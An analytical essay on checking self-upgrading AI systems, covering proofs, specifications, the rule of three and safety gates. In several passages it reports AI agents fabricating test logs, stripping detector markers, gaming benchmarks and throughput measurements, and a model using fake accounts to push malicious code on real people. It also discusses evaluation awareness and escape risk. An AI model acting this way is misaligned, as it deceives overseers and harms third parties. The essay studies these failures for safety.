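A one-time fall in the cost of proof lowers only c in T = c × Sᵏ / V. If k is 2, a 27-fold reduction in c offsets about a fivefold increase in S. As S grows further, checking capacity V has to keep rising to prevent T from increasing.

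According to press reports on the Anthropic project, verification speed doubled about every two months across models released from May to September 2026. If that rate held for a year, capacity would double six times, to 64 times its starting level. The table shows how much a system could grow over that year without its checks taking longer, both at this rate and if capacity doubled only every six months.

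| How the work of checking grows | Growth in a year if capacity doubles every two months | Growth in a year if capacity doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size (k = 1) | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| With the square of size (k = 2) | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| With the cube of size (k = 3) | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Doubles with every added on/off flag | 6 more flags | 2 more flags |

The second row matches the pattern that Matichuk and colleagues found in the seL4 proofs. A program the size of seL4 that grew eightfold a year would pass a million lines in about two years and three months, and each full check would take no longer than the first. Ordinary software rarely grows that fast, so these numbers strongly support the optimists. Even the slower rate would let the program double every year.

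The numbers are based on a trend observed for only four months, from May to September, which is enough time for two doublings. A one-year forecast covers a period three times as long. Early progress on a new task often comes from removing obvious inefficiencies, which can happen only once. The trend also comes from one project, and nobody has shown that proofs about kernels, or about the more general harnesses that Lim and colleagues want, are speeding up at the same rate.

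A team can finish sooner by running more agents at once, but this costs the same or more. Lim and colleagues say the token cost of generating proofs (the cost of the text a model reads and writes) still has to come down. For a system that has to re-check itself after every upgrade, this cost may matter more than the waiting time.

The last row of the table applies to checks that have to visit every state. The projects above avoided that problem because their proofs used general arguments instead of listing cases.

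### Where AI helps less

Donaldson expects AI to transform the difficult work of writing long proofs. He is less sure that it will change much for automatic search methods such as model checking, because a language model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller".

That is true of an existing system, but an AI that designs its own upgrades could choose a simpler system, like the machines that pass around a single token. Donaldson does see a smaller role for AI alongside automatic tools. For example, when a harmless edit breaks a proof in a language like Dafny, an agent could keep adjusting the hints and solver settings until the proof works again.

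He considers the objection that finding proofs is also intractable, yet AI does it well. He answers that writing proofs is more like ordinary programming than like an NP-hard search. This seems plausible for software that somebody designed, because programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and the proof spells that reason out in full. The argument is weaker for code that an automated search produced by trial and error, because there may be no such reason to spell out.

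AI could also reduce the work of updating proofs when code changes. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after such edits. If they can do this mostly unaided, De Millo and colleagues' argument that programs that keep changing are not worth verifying would "lose much of its force". The seL4 team spent about a person-year on repairs after adding reply capabilities, so a similar change to a large verified program would be a good test of whether models can do this work.

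Real programming languages have many awkward features that research tools ignore, and Donaldson thinks coding agents can now do much of the tedious work of supporting them. Agents also make it easier to start using a proof assistant. He predicts that many more people will know enough of the subject to use it, but that fewer will understand it deeply, because people learn partly by being stuck for a while. Having fewer experts could become a problem, since someone still has to judge whether a theorem states what was intended.

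Donaldson and colleagues in London and Lausanne have started a project called Keystone to verify the software that runs language models for their users. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the next token must be a particular mathematical function of the model's weights and the text so far, whatever shortcuts the software takes to compute it quickly. An AI could therefore help prove that the program running it is correct, but, as with Freivalds' test, the AI's answers could still be bad.

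### What a checked proof still rests on

People who rely on a typical proof from the Anthropic project don't need to read its 600,000 lines, but according to Lim and colleagues they still have to trust the harness, the exact statement of the theorem, the formal models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq proof checker. The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical computer.

According to OpenNET, these models leave out multithreaded programs, programs that load shared libraries while running, and faulty hardware. The models can also be wrong about what they include, so a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion about the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

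Trusted definitions can be long, too. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. A proof checker can't check whether those lines describe the real processor, so people use reviews and tests. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and its results matched those of CPython, the standard version, in 99.95% of cases. The remaining differences, which would come to about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

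In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) take the same precaution with CPython itself. Their agents copy its functions into Lean and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counts as finished only after a second agent has reviewed the work. By November they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

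Faults can also lie in the software that verified code runs on. In *who watches the watchers*, the programmer kirancodes fuzzed lean-zip, a verified Lean implementation of the zlib compression library, and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct, so they could all be valid while a program that used the library was still open to attack. A fault like this affects any other program that uses the same part of the runtime, whatever has been proved about that program.

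A bug in the proof checker itself would be worse, because the checker might then accept a proof of something false. AI makes this long-standing risk more of a concern. A person who writes a proof usually has an honest argument in mind and is unlikely to stumble on an obscure flaw in the checker. An AI agent that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and whose only goal is to get one accepted, is more likely to find the flaw and has no reason to avoid it. The Anthropic project guarded against this kind of shortcut in patches, where an auditor can look for it, but hardly anyone would notice one in a 600,000-line proof.

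One defense is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. According to Lean, disagreements between its independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. This works less well if the checkers share a mistaken rule.

Another defense is to prove the checker correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for proof-carrying BPF. BPF lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel, and in the proof-carrying variant each program comes with a certificate showing that it is safe. Keel and an unverified checker called BCF were tested on about 64 million deliberately damaged certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Some of the certificates set off internal warnings in BCF's checker, which would halt the whole machine on some configurations. But a proof that a checker is sound must itself be checked, so people still have to trust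 at least one checker that nobody has proved correct.

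## Can "better reasoning" be written down as a specification?

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so proofs that are easy to produce help a self-improving system only if somebody can state exactly what an upgrade should achieve. If the upgrade is meant to improve the system's reasoning, the specification has to define better reasoning precisely enough for a proof checker to use.

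An upgrade that only makes a system faster avoids this problem, because the old version serves as its specification. Nobody has to explain what makes the old answers good, and timing both versions shows whether the new one is faster.

A specification can also leave some of the new version's behavior open. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents sped up lean-zip, the verified compression library, by repeatedly rewriting it. After each change, Lean checked a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust, although some other libraries were faster than both. A routine that left every file uncompressed would also give back the original, so the project still needs benchmarks to tell whether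 a rewrite is an improvement.

An upgrade meant to produce better conclusions has to change some answers, so the old version can't be the specification. If the old version would approve a drug for human trials and the new version would reject it, the specification has to determine which is right, and do the same for every other input on which they disagree. The old version can determine this only if the better answer is easier to recognize than to find.

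### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made the purest attempt to base self-improvement on proof. His machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them. The machine's goal is to maximize its utility, which Schmidhuber typically defines as

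u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

Here r(t) is the reward the machine receives at time t, T is the end of its life, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

The right-hand side already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting for one isn't worthwhile.

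The machine needs axioms before it can prove anything of this kind. Some describe the hardware, the machine's starting state (including its own program), and the rules of arithmetic and probability. Engineers know how to write these, and the formal model of RISC-V in the Anthropic project is an example. Other axioms define "better" by setting the costs and rewards, the ways the environment may respond, and the utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. By that definition, better reasoning is whatever makes both bits 1 more often, which could include tampering with the sensor.

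The environment axioms cause a different difficulty if they state only that the environment follows some computable rule. For any change in the machine's conclusions, some possible environment fits everything the machine has seen so far but makes that change harmful, much like the sequences Legg built to defeat any given predictor. So no proof can show that the change helps in every environment the axioms allow. The designer can exclude some environments or assign each a probability, but whether an upgrade counts as an improvement then depends on those choices.

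It is easier to prove that a speedup is worthwhile. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might readily prove this about doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, because over a long life the change would save far more time than it takes to make. His example of an easy proof about changed behavior is much more artificial. In it, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, and the axioms make this simple to prove.

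The machine has stayed theoretical partly because the first proof would take so long to find. Its initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 50 instructions long, the search takes about 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's guarantee that the search is optimal ignores constant factors such as this one. Yampolskiy calls such searches theoretically optimal but infeasible in practice. Modern AI provers could replace this blind search, but they would still need axioms about the world that nobody knows how to write.

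### Scores instead of proofs

Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy reviews, concluded that self-programming has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues took this experimental approach with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

Its agents are programs that use a language model to write code. They can edit their own source code but not the model's weights. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies logs of its failed tasks and edits its own code to create a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its benchmark score. An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay and may have better descendants.

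Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and having an agent try several solutions and pick one.

Some agents also claimed to have run tests they had never run, and made up the logs. The researchers tried to reduce these fabrications with the same process, using a detector that relied on markers in the agents' output. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. Requiring a proof would not have helped if the specification had been "the detector finds no fabrications", because that descendant did meet it.

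### The database that stored nothing

Ordinary software has the same problem. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's conference notes, recounts a talk by the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. He described a coding agent that had to build the fastest possible key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. One version was six times faster than anything before it. The agent had worked out that the benchmark generated its test values with a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, so its database stored nothing and calculated each value on request.

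Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that the database passed its tests. Nobody had written down that it must store whatever values users supply, and the test values were predictable in a way that real data isn't. A formal specification could have ruled this database out by requiring that, for every value v saved under a key k, reading k returns v until somebody changes it. This requirement would cover values that don't follow the pattern in the test data.

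The requirement is easy to write once somebody has seen the failure. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) reports experiments from Jitskit, the project behind Stoica's example. The researchers specified four operations and how a store must behave after a crash, and they reported a store's speed only after it had passed five tests. These tests covered crashes and partly written values, which database engineers already know to worry about.

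In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Jitskit $50 to build a data store for their own hardware and got a fast one that lost updates. In a typical lost update, two programs each read a counter at 5, add 1 and save 6, when the total should be 7. Jitskit had exploited vague wording in the requirements about consistency across several operations. They propose a library of formal specifications from which an agent would assemble the requirements for each new database. This should suit databases unusually well, because they all use the same few operations and guarantees. Zheng and colleagues also expect that stronger models may find subtler loopholes wherever the requirements stay vague, so more capable models alone could make the problem worse.

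A minimum standard of quality doesn't always prevent gaming. In the *InferenceBench* benchmark, AI agents speed up the software that runs a language model. The 2026 paper reports that GPT-5.3 Codex subverted the measurement and submitted a server with a claimed speed of 118 million tokens a second. The server still passed the quality check, which required at least 95% as many correct answers as the original. The original had answered 128 of 500 questions correctly, so the threshold was 121.6, and the submitted server answered 122 correctly.

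### Proofs that establish too little

Formal specifications can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about code that an AI has written and proved: whether the verifier accepts it, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

The first step was to reproduce a published method for writing programs in Dafny and translating them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 1,447 short programming problems from three benchmarks.

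| Result | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had confirmed that these programs always finish, among other things, but nothing general about their answers. The last row is a less reliable sign of a weak proof, because a program can state a meaningful postcondition without referring to a separate specification. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate.

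The VCG system requires every proof to refer to the specification, but the specification itself can still be wrong. In an example from the VCG paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification accepts any answer that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

On two sets of Rust programming problems, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified programs, but 124 of the first group (11.5%) and 229 of the second (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from translation errors or faulty tests rather than bad specifications. The 1,316 programs in the second group that passed the hidden tests then went through a further check, which included testing whether each postcondition rejected wrong answers. Only 535 (40.7%) passed, so most of the working programs had proofs that didn't fully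 establish that they worked. All of these results come from one model on small problems, and larger programs have more requirements to get wrong.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a subtler failure. A model had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct result is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite research that found such silent corrections in every specially trained translation model tested. The models that were best at translating true statements had the worst record. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level statements passed Lean's basic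 checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

AI does better when people supply the specification. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with descriptions of what each should do, and asked for the additional annotations a verifier needs. The models preserved the intended meaning of the code and its pre- and postconditions in more than 91% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Most errors came from poor knowledge of the verifier, a weakness newer models may well have overcome.

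For some software, it is unclear what the specification should cover. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define fairly exactly what an engine must do, but what makes a seat good depends on guidelines, users' wishes and taste. He would name the properties proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified". A general reasoning system needs both sorts of quality, since there are exact requirements for its arithmetic but not for its judgment about which problem to work on.

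### Testing a mind above one's own level

Yampolskiy's list of obstacles includes testing for intelligence above one's own level, which is hard because an examiner normally needs to know the right answers. If an AI writes a test that it can answer perfectly, a slightly better successor and a far better one will both get full marks. If its answer key contains mistakes, a better successor will lose marks for correcting them.

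The difficulty goes away when something other than the examiner's judgment settles the right answer. A poor chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by letting them play each other, because the rules determine who wins. Mathematics has a similar advantage. According to Metadata, Stoica began his talk with AI proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. A proof checker can confirm such proofs by checking each step mechanically. A system could therefore accept a successor that proves more theorems in the same time, or proves some that the old version couldn't. This measure doesn't cover whether the theorems are worth proving. It also doesn't cover the translation of real problems into formal ones, where the model in Tolmach and Klaus's example went wrong.

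Predictive accuracy extends the idea to the rest of the world. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability it actually believes, so the rule doesn't reward false confidence.

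Even so, small improvements take a lot of data to detect. Suppose an upgrade changes a system's answers to 5% of yes-or-no questions, from wrong to right on 3% and from right to wrong on 2%. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 4,000 settled questions to have a good chance of detecting the gain. Questions about tomorrow's weather soon provide that many, but a policy's effects over 20 years take too long to observe. Some questions never get settled. If the new version rejects a drug that the old version approved, and nobody runs a trial, nobody finds out which version was right.

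Calibration, another partial specification, requires that events a system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated system gives people a good idea of how much to rely on it. But if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing which days will be wet. An upgrade could even improve calibration by making forecasts vaguer.

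Limits on behavior, such as the guarded deletion routine, are the easiest of these requirements to prove, and one proof can cover every later version. They don't require the reasoning to improve, so a system that does nothing may satisfy them. Designers could therefore use them as the lean-zip project uses its theorem. A proof would keep each upgrade within fixed limits, and tests on settled questions would be used to judge whether it was an improvement. This seems the most workable arrangement, although a successor might still game the tests, and benchmarks are a poor measure of rare failures.

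Such a system would also have to assume that an upgrade that reasons better on settled questions also reasons better on the others. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, provides some evidence on whether improvements carry over in this way. Its agents rewrite the code around their language model, and a grade determines which rewrites are kept. The researchers then tested agents from one lineage on a different kind of task, writing fast programs for graphics chips, and counted how often they gamed the score. The first agent did so in 55% of 38 cases, two later ones in 39% and 32%, and a human-designed agent in 39%. The grade had never measured gaming, so selection on one kind of task did improve behavior on another. But the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible, and the last agent's advantage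 over the human-designed one was only about three cases.

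## Can testing find rare failures?

Nobody can write a full specification of better reasoning, so a self-upgrading system will have to rely on tests for much of its checking. Testing is good at finding faults. Around 2014 Donaldson began moving from formal methods to fuzzing, which worked on programs with millions of lines and found bugs that developers quickly fixed. When fuzzing finds nothing, the program may be correct, but earlier fuzzing may also have already found the bugs that such tests can reach, or the tests may be weak. In the Anthropic project, random tests missed most of the planted bugs.

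The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that tests can reveal bugs but can't prove that none are left. But tests can put an upper bound on how often a system fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets in use. Engineers draw N test situations at random from the same mix, and the system passes every test. The chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, they solve

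(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

If a system passes all N tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 passes the bound is 1 in 1,000, and halving it takes twice as many tests. If the system fails once in N tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/N. If the engineers then fix the fault, they strictly have a new system and must start counting again.

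The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × N), and they may not know d. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. The search missed a fourth case because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

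Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding those four again is some evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how many subtler cases the method would miss.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

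In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish reliability at this level by running a program and counting failures. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, still require enormous amounts of testing.

They also considered having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each version would take about 11 years instead of 342,000. But separate teams' programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. Copies of one AI are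 even less likely to fail independently, since they share the same weights and tend to fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive another t hours is

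T / (T + t).

A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of surviving another year. An engineer who tests a system for only a thousand hours and wants to claim it will run for a billion without failing must have been almost as confident of that before the tests began.

Running many copies of a program at once can speed up testing. A million copies could accumulate 3 billion hours in about 125 days, and a popular AI service handles so many requests that even very rare failures will soon occur. But the copies have to run in different situations, and many short runs can't replace a long one. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power after 248 days of continuous operation, because a software counter would overflow. A million copies that each ran for 125 days would have stopped before the counter overflowed.

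A simulator can also speed up testing by running faster than real time or concentrating on dangerous situations. If dangerous situations make up one hour in 10,000, and failures happen only then, 300,000 hours of testing are enough. But the engineers need another reason to believe that failures happen only then, because tests confined to those hours can't show whether the system fails at other times.

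Evidence from outside the tests can also help. A proof may cover part of the system, or a similar design may have a long service record. For an upgrade, the most useful such evidence is the previous version's record, if the change is small and engineers understand its effects. After retraining, they can't be sure how much of that record still applies.

### How risk adds up over upgrades

If each upgrade has a 0.1% chance of a serious undetected fault, the 37% chance of having none after 1,000 upgrades drops below 1% after 5,000. Any fixed risk per upgrade, however small, makes a serious fault almost certain in the end. To keep the total risk bounded forever, the risks of successive upgrades must have a finite sum:

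r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … < ∞.

The chance that at least one upgrade introduces a serious fault is no more than the sum of the upgrades' individual risks. For example, if the first upgrade has a 0.1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2%.

Suppose each test simulates a version's whole period of service, so that the failure rate per test equals the risk that the version fails in service. The first upgrade then needs 3,000 tests without a failure, the second 6,000 and the third 12,000. After 20 doublings, an upgrade needs more than 3 billion.

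Halving the risk each time is stricter than necessary. If the nth upgrade has a risk of 0.1%/n², the total risk across all upgrades is about 0.16%, and the number of tests required grows with the square of n. The 21st upgrade then needs 1.3 million tests, and the thousandth needs 3 billion.

A risk of 0.1%/n at the nth upgrade is not low enough in theory to guarantee safety forever, because the sum of the risks grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the total over a million upgrades would be only about 1.4%. A designer who cares about a finite number of upgrades can therefore manage with far fewer tests than one who wants a permanent guarantee.

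### Why a strict gate rejects good upgrades

A gate also has to let useful upgrades through. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that measure some features of a proposed version, such as its test scores, and then accept or reject it. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposed version if that version is unsafe, and tₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that risk stays bounded, and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

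These goals conflict if safe and unsafe versions can produce the same measurements. To accept fewer unsafe versions, the gate has to be stricter, which makes it reject more safe ones too. Scrivens shows that

tₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, then under the theorem's assumptions there is a suitable β for which the limits on tₙ have a finite sum. The gate will then almost certainly stop accepting upgrades at some point.

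Scrivens also calculates the effect over a finite number of steps. Suppose safe and unsafe versions have bell-shaped distributions of scores, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. Suppose also that there are a million proposals and that δₙ, the allowed chance of accepting an unsafe version, is one in a million at each step. The gate must set its cutoff about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in a million safe versions score that high. Scrivens compares this with a proof-based gate that accepts no unsafe versions and half of all safe ones, or 500,000 in a million.

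The proof-based gate starts from a version already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and a proof shows that the path moves by at most 10 metres per unit of change in the robot's weights. Any change smaller than 0.2 units is then safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change. This guarantee covers the situations in which engineers measured the original 2-metre margin.

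Scrivens's impossibility theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The measurements overlap, so that no set of results comes only from safe versions.
- The distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same from one upgrade to the next, although a weaker version of the theorem allows some change.
- Weights vary continuously, which excludes systems that choose from a finite list of upgrades.
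- The risk per upgrade falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1. If it falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, a statistical gate may be able to accept upgrades forever, though the limit over a finite number of steps still applies.

The statistical gate's acceptance rate depends heavily on the amount of overlap. If the averages were five standard deviations apart instead of one, the gate would accept about 600,000 in a million safe versions by the same formula, more than the proof-based gate. At the separations Scrivens reports for three physical control systems, between 0.06 and 0.09, it would accept one or two in a million. Safe and unsafe upgrades to a large AI system might be easier or harder to tell apart.

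The quality of the proposals matters too, because δₙ is the chance of accepting a version if that version is unsafe. If only one proposal in 100 is unsafe, δₙ can be 100 times higher for the same actual risk. The gate would then accept about 3,300 of every million safe versions instead of 87.

Like a classifier, the proof-based gate is a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement, although Scrivens presents the result as a contrast between classification and proof. The theorem doesn't apply to this gate because no unsafe version lies within the permitted distance, so the overlap assumption fails. A statistical gate could avoid the theorem in the same way if it measured a property that unsafe versions never have.

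With this escape, the gate can accept changes forever, but they all have to stay within a fixed distance of the original version. To go further, somebody has to verify a new starting point. For a network with the dimensions of a 7-billion-weight language model, Scrivens's closed-form bound allows about two training steps.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changing 147,456 added weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the original value. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but 92 of the 100 sampled outside it were safe too. By the rule of three, 50 passes rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The limit on how much a change could matter was also estimated from samples, with a safety factor of five, so for a network of this size the guarantee of zero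 unsafe upgrades still depended on testing.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some methods try to estimate a failure rate without waiting for a failure. A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so each question has some probability of producing a bad answer, and researchers can often estimate that probability even when it is tiny. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities for a set of test questions, then extrapolate from the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

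Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻¹² probability of producing a harmful behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁹ probability. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in questions shrinks it by the same factor, which gives 10⁻⁶·⁷⁵ for 10,000 questions and about 10⁻³·⁸, or 1 in 6,300, for a million. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousandfold increase in questions. The behaviors they forecast included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions.

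Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often each of several transformers, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too low to measure with the number of samples their methods could use.

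One group of methods ran the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to the internal numbers it uses to choose its next token, and extrapolated from that distribution how often the model would favor the rare token. These methods did not need to find an input that produced the rare token. Importance sampling instead searched for inputs likely to produce it and weighted the results to correct for the search. If the search tried an input 1,000 times as often as it would occur naturally, each success with that input counted as a thousandth of a success.

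Importance sampling and estimating from the model's internals both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. Estimating from the internals would be more valuable where nobody can find a failing input, but these experiments show little about how well it would work on a large model or on a behavior more complicated than producing a single token.

Later work has tried to predict the behavior of full-sized models. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it could forecast a model's behavior before release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. But the method could not forecast behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled a billion messages a day, a behavior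 that occurred once in a million messages would be too rare to forecast but would still occur 1,000 times a day.

Extrapolation also assumes that rare failures are extreme versions of more common behavior. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, its answers to other questions won't reveal this. An estimate that is accurate for one mix of questions may also be inaccurate for another.

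### When tests differ from use

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than the older rocket. A number in the software became too large for the space reserved for it, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem, because that rocket never built up horizontal speed so quickly.

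A small difference in the mix of inputs can matter just as much. Suppose a system always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up one in a million tests but one in 1,000 requests in actual use. The system has about a 5% chance of passing 3 million tests. If it did, engineers would put its failure rate below one in a million, but the rate in actual use would be a thousand times higher. Attackers create such differences deliberately by repeating whatever request makes a system fail.

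An AI system can also respond to the test itself. In a simple case, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector looked for. A more capable model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 1% are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound on its failure rate there is 300/N instead of 3/N. If it recognizes every test, testing can't bound that rate at all. Testers usually don't know what percentage of tests a model recognizes.

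Evaluation awareness became a practical dispute in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

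Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, XenoSpectrum reports. A falling failure rate across a series of upgrades would be good news if it came from better training, but it could be misleading if the models knew they were being tested.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A model that takes more risks in what appears to be a simulation could do harm because of such an error, even if it would have behaved well with accurate instructions.

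Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is still no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks. She thinks it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk could be, even over the next few months.

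Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to rule out the most worrying case, a severe misalignment that appears across many situations but remains undetected. It calls this "very unlikely", citing experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way the company trained its current models, and tests of those models. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, evidence from earlier models would be a poor guide to a successor.

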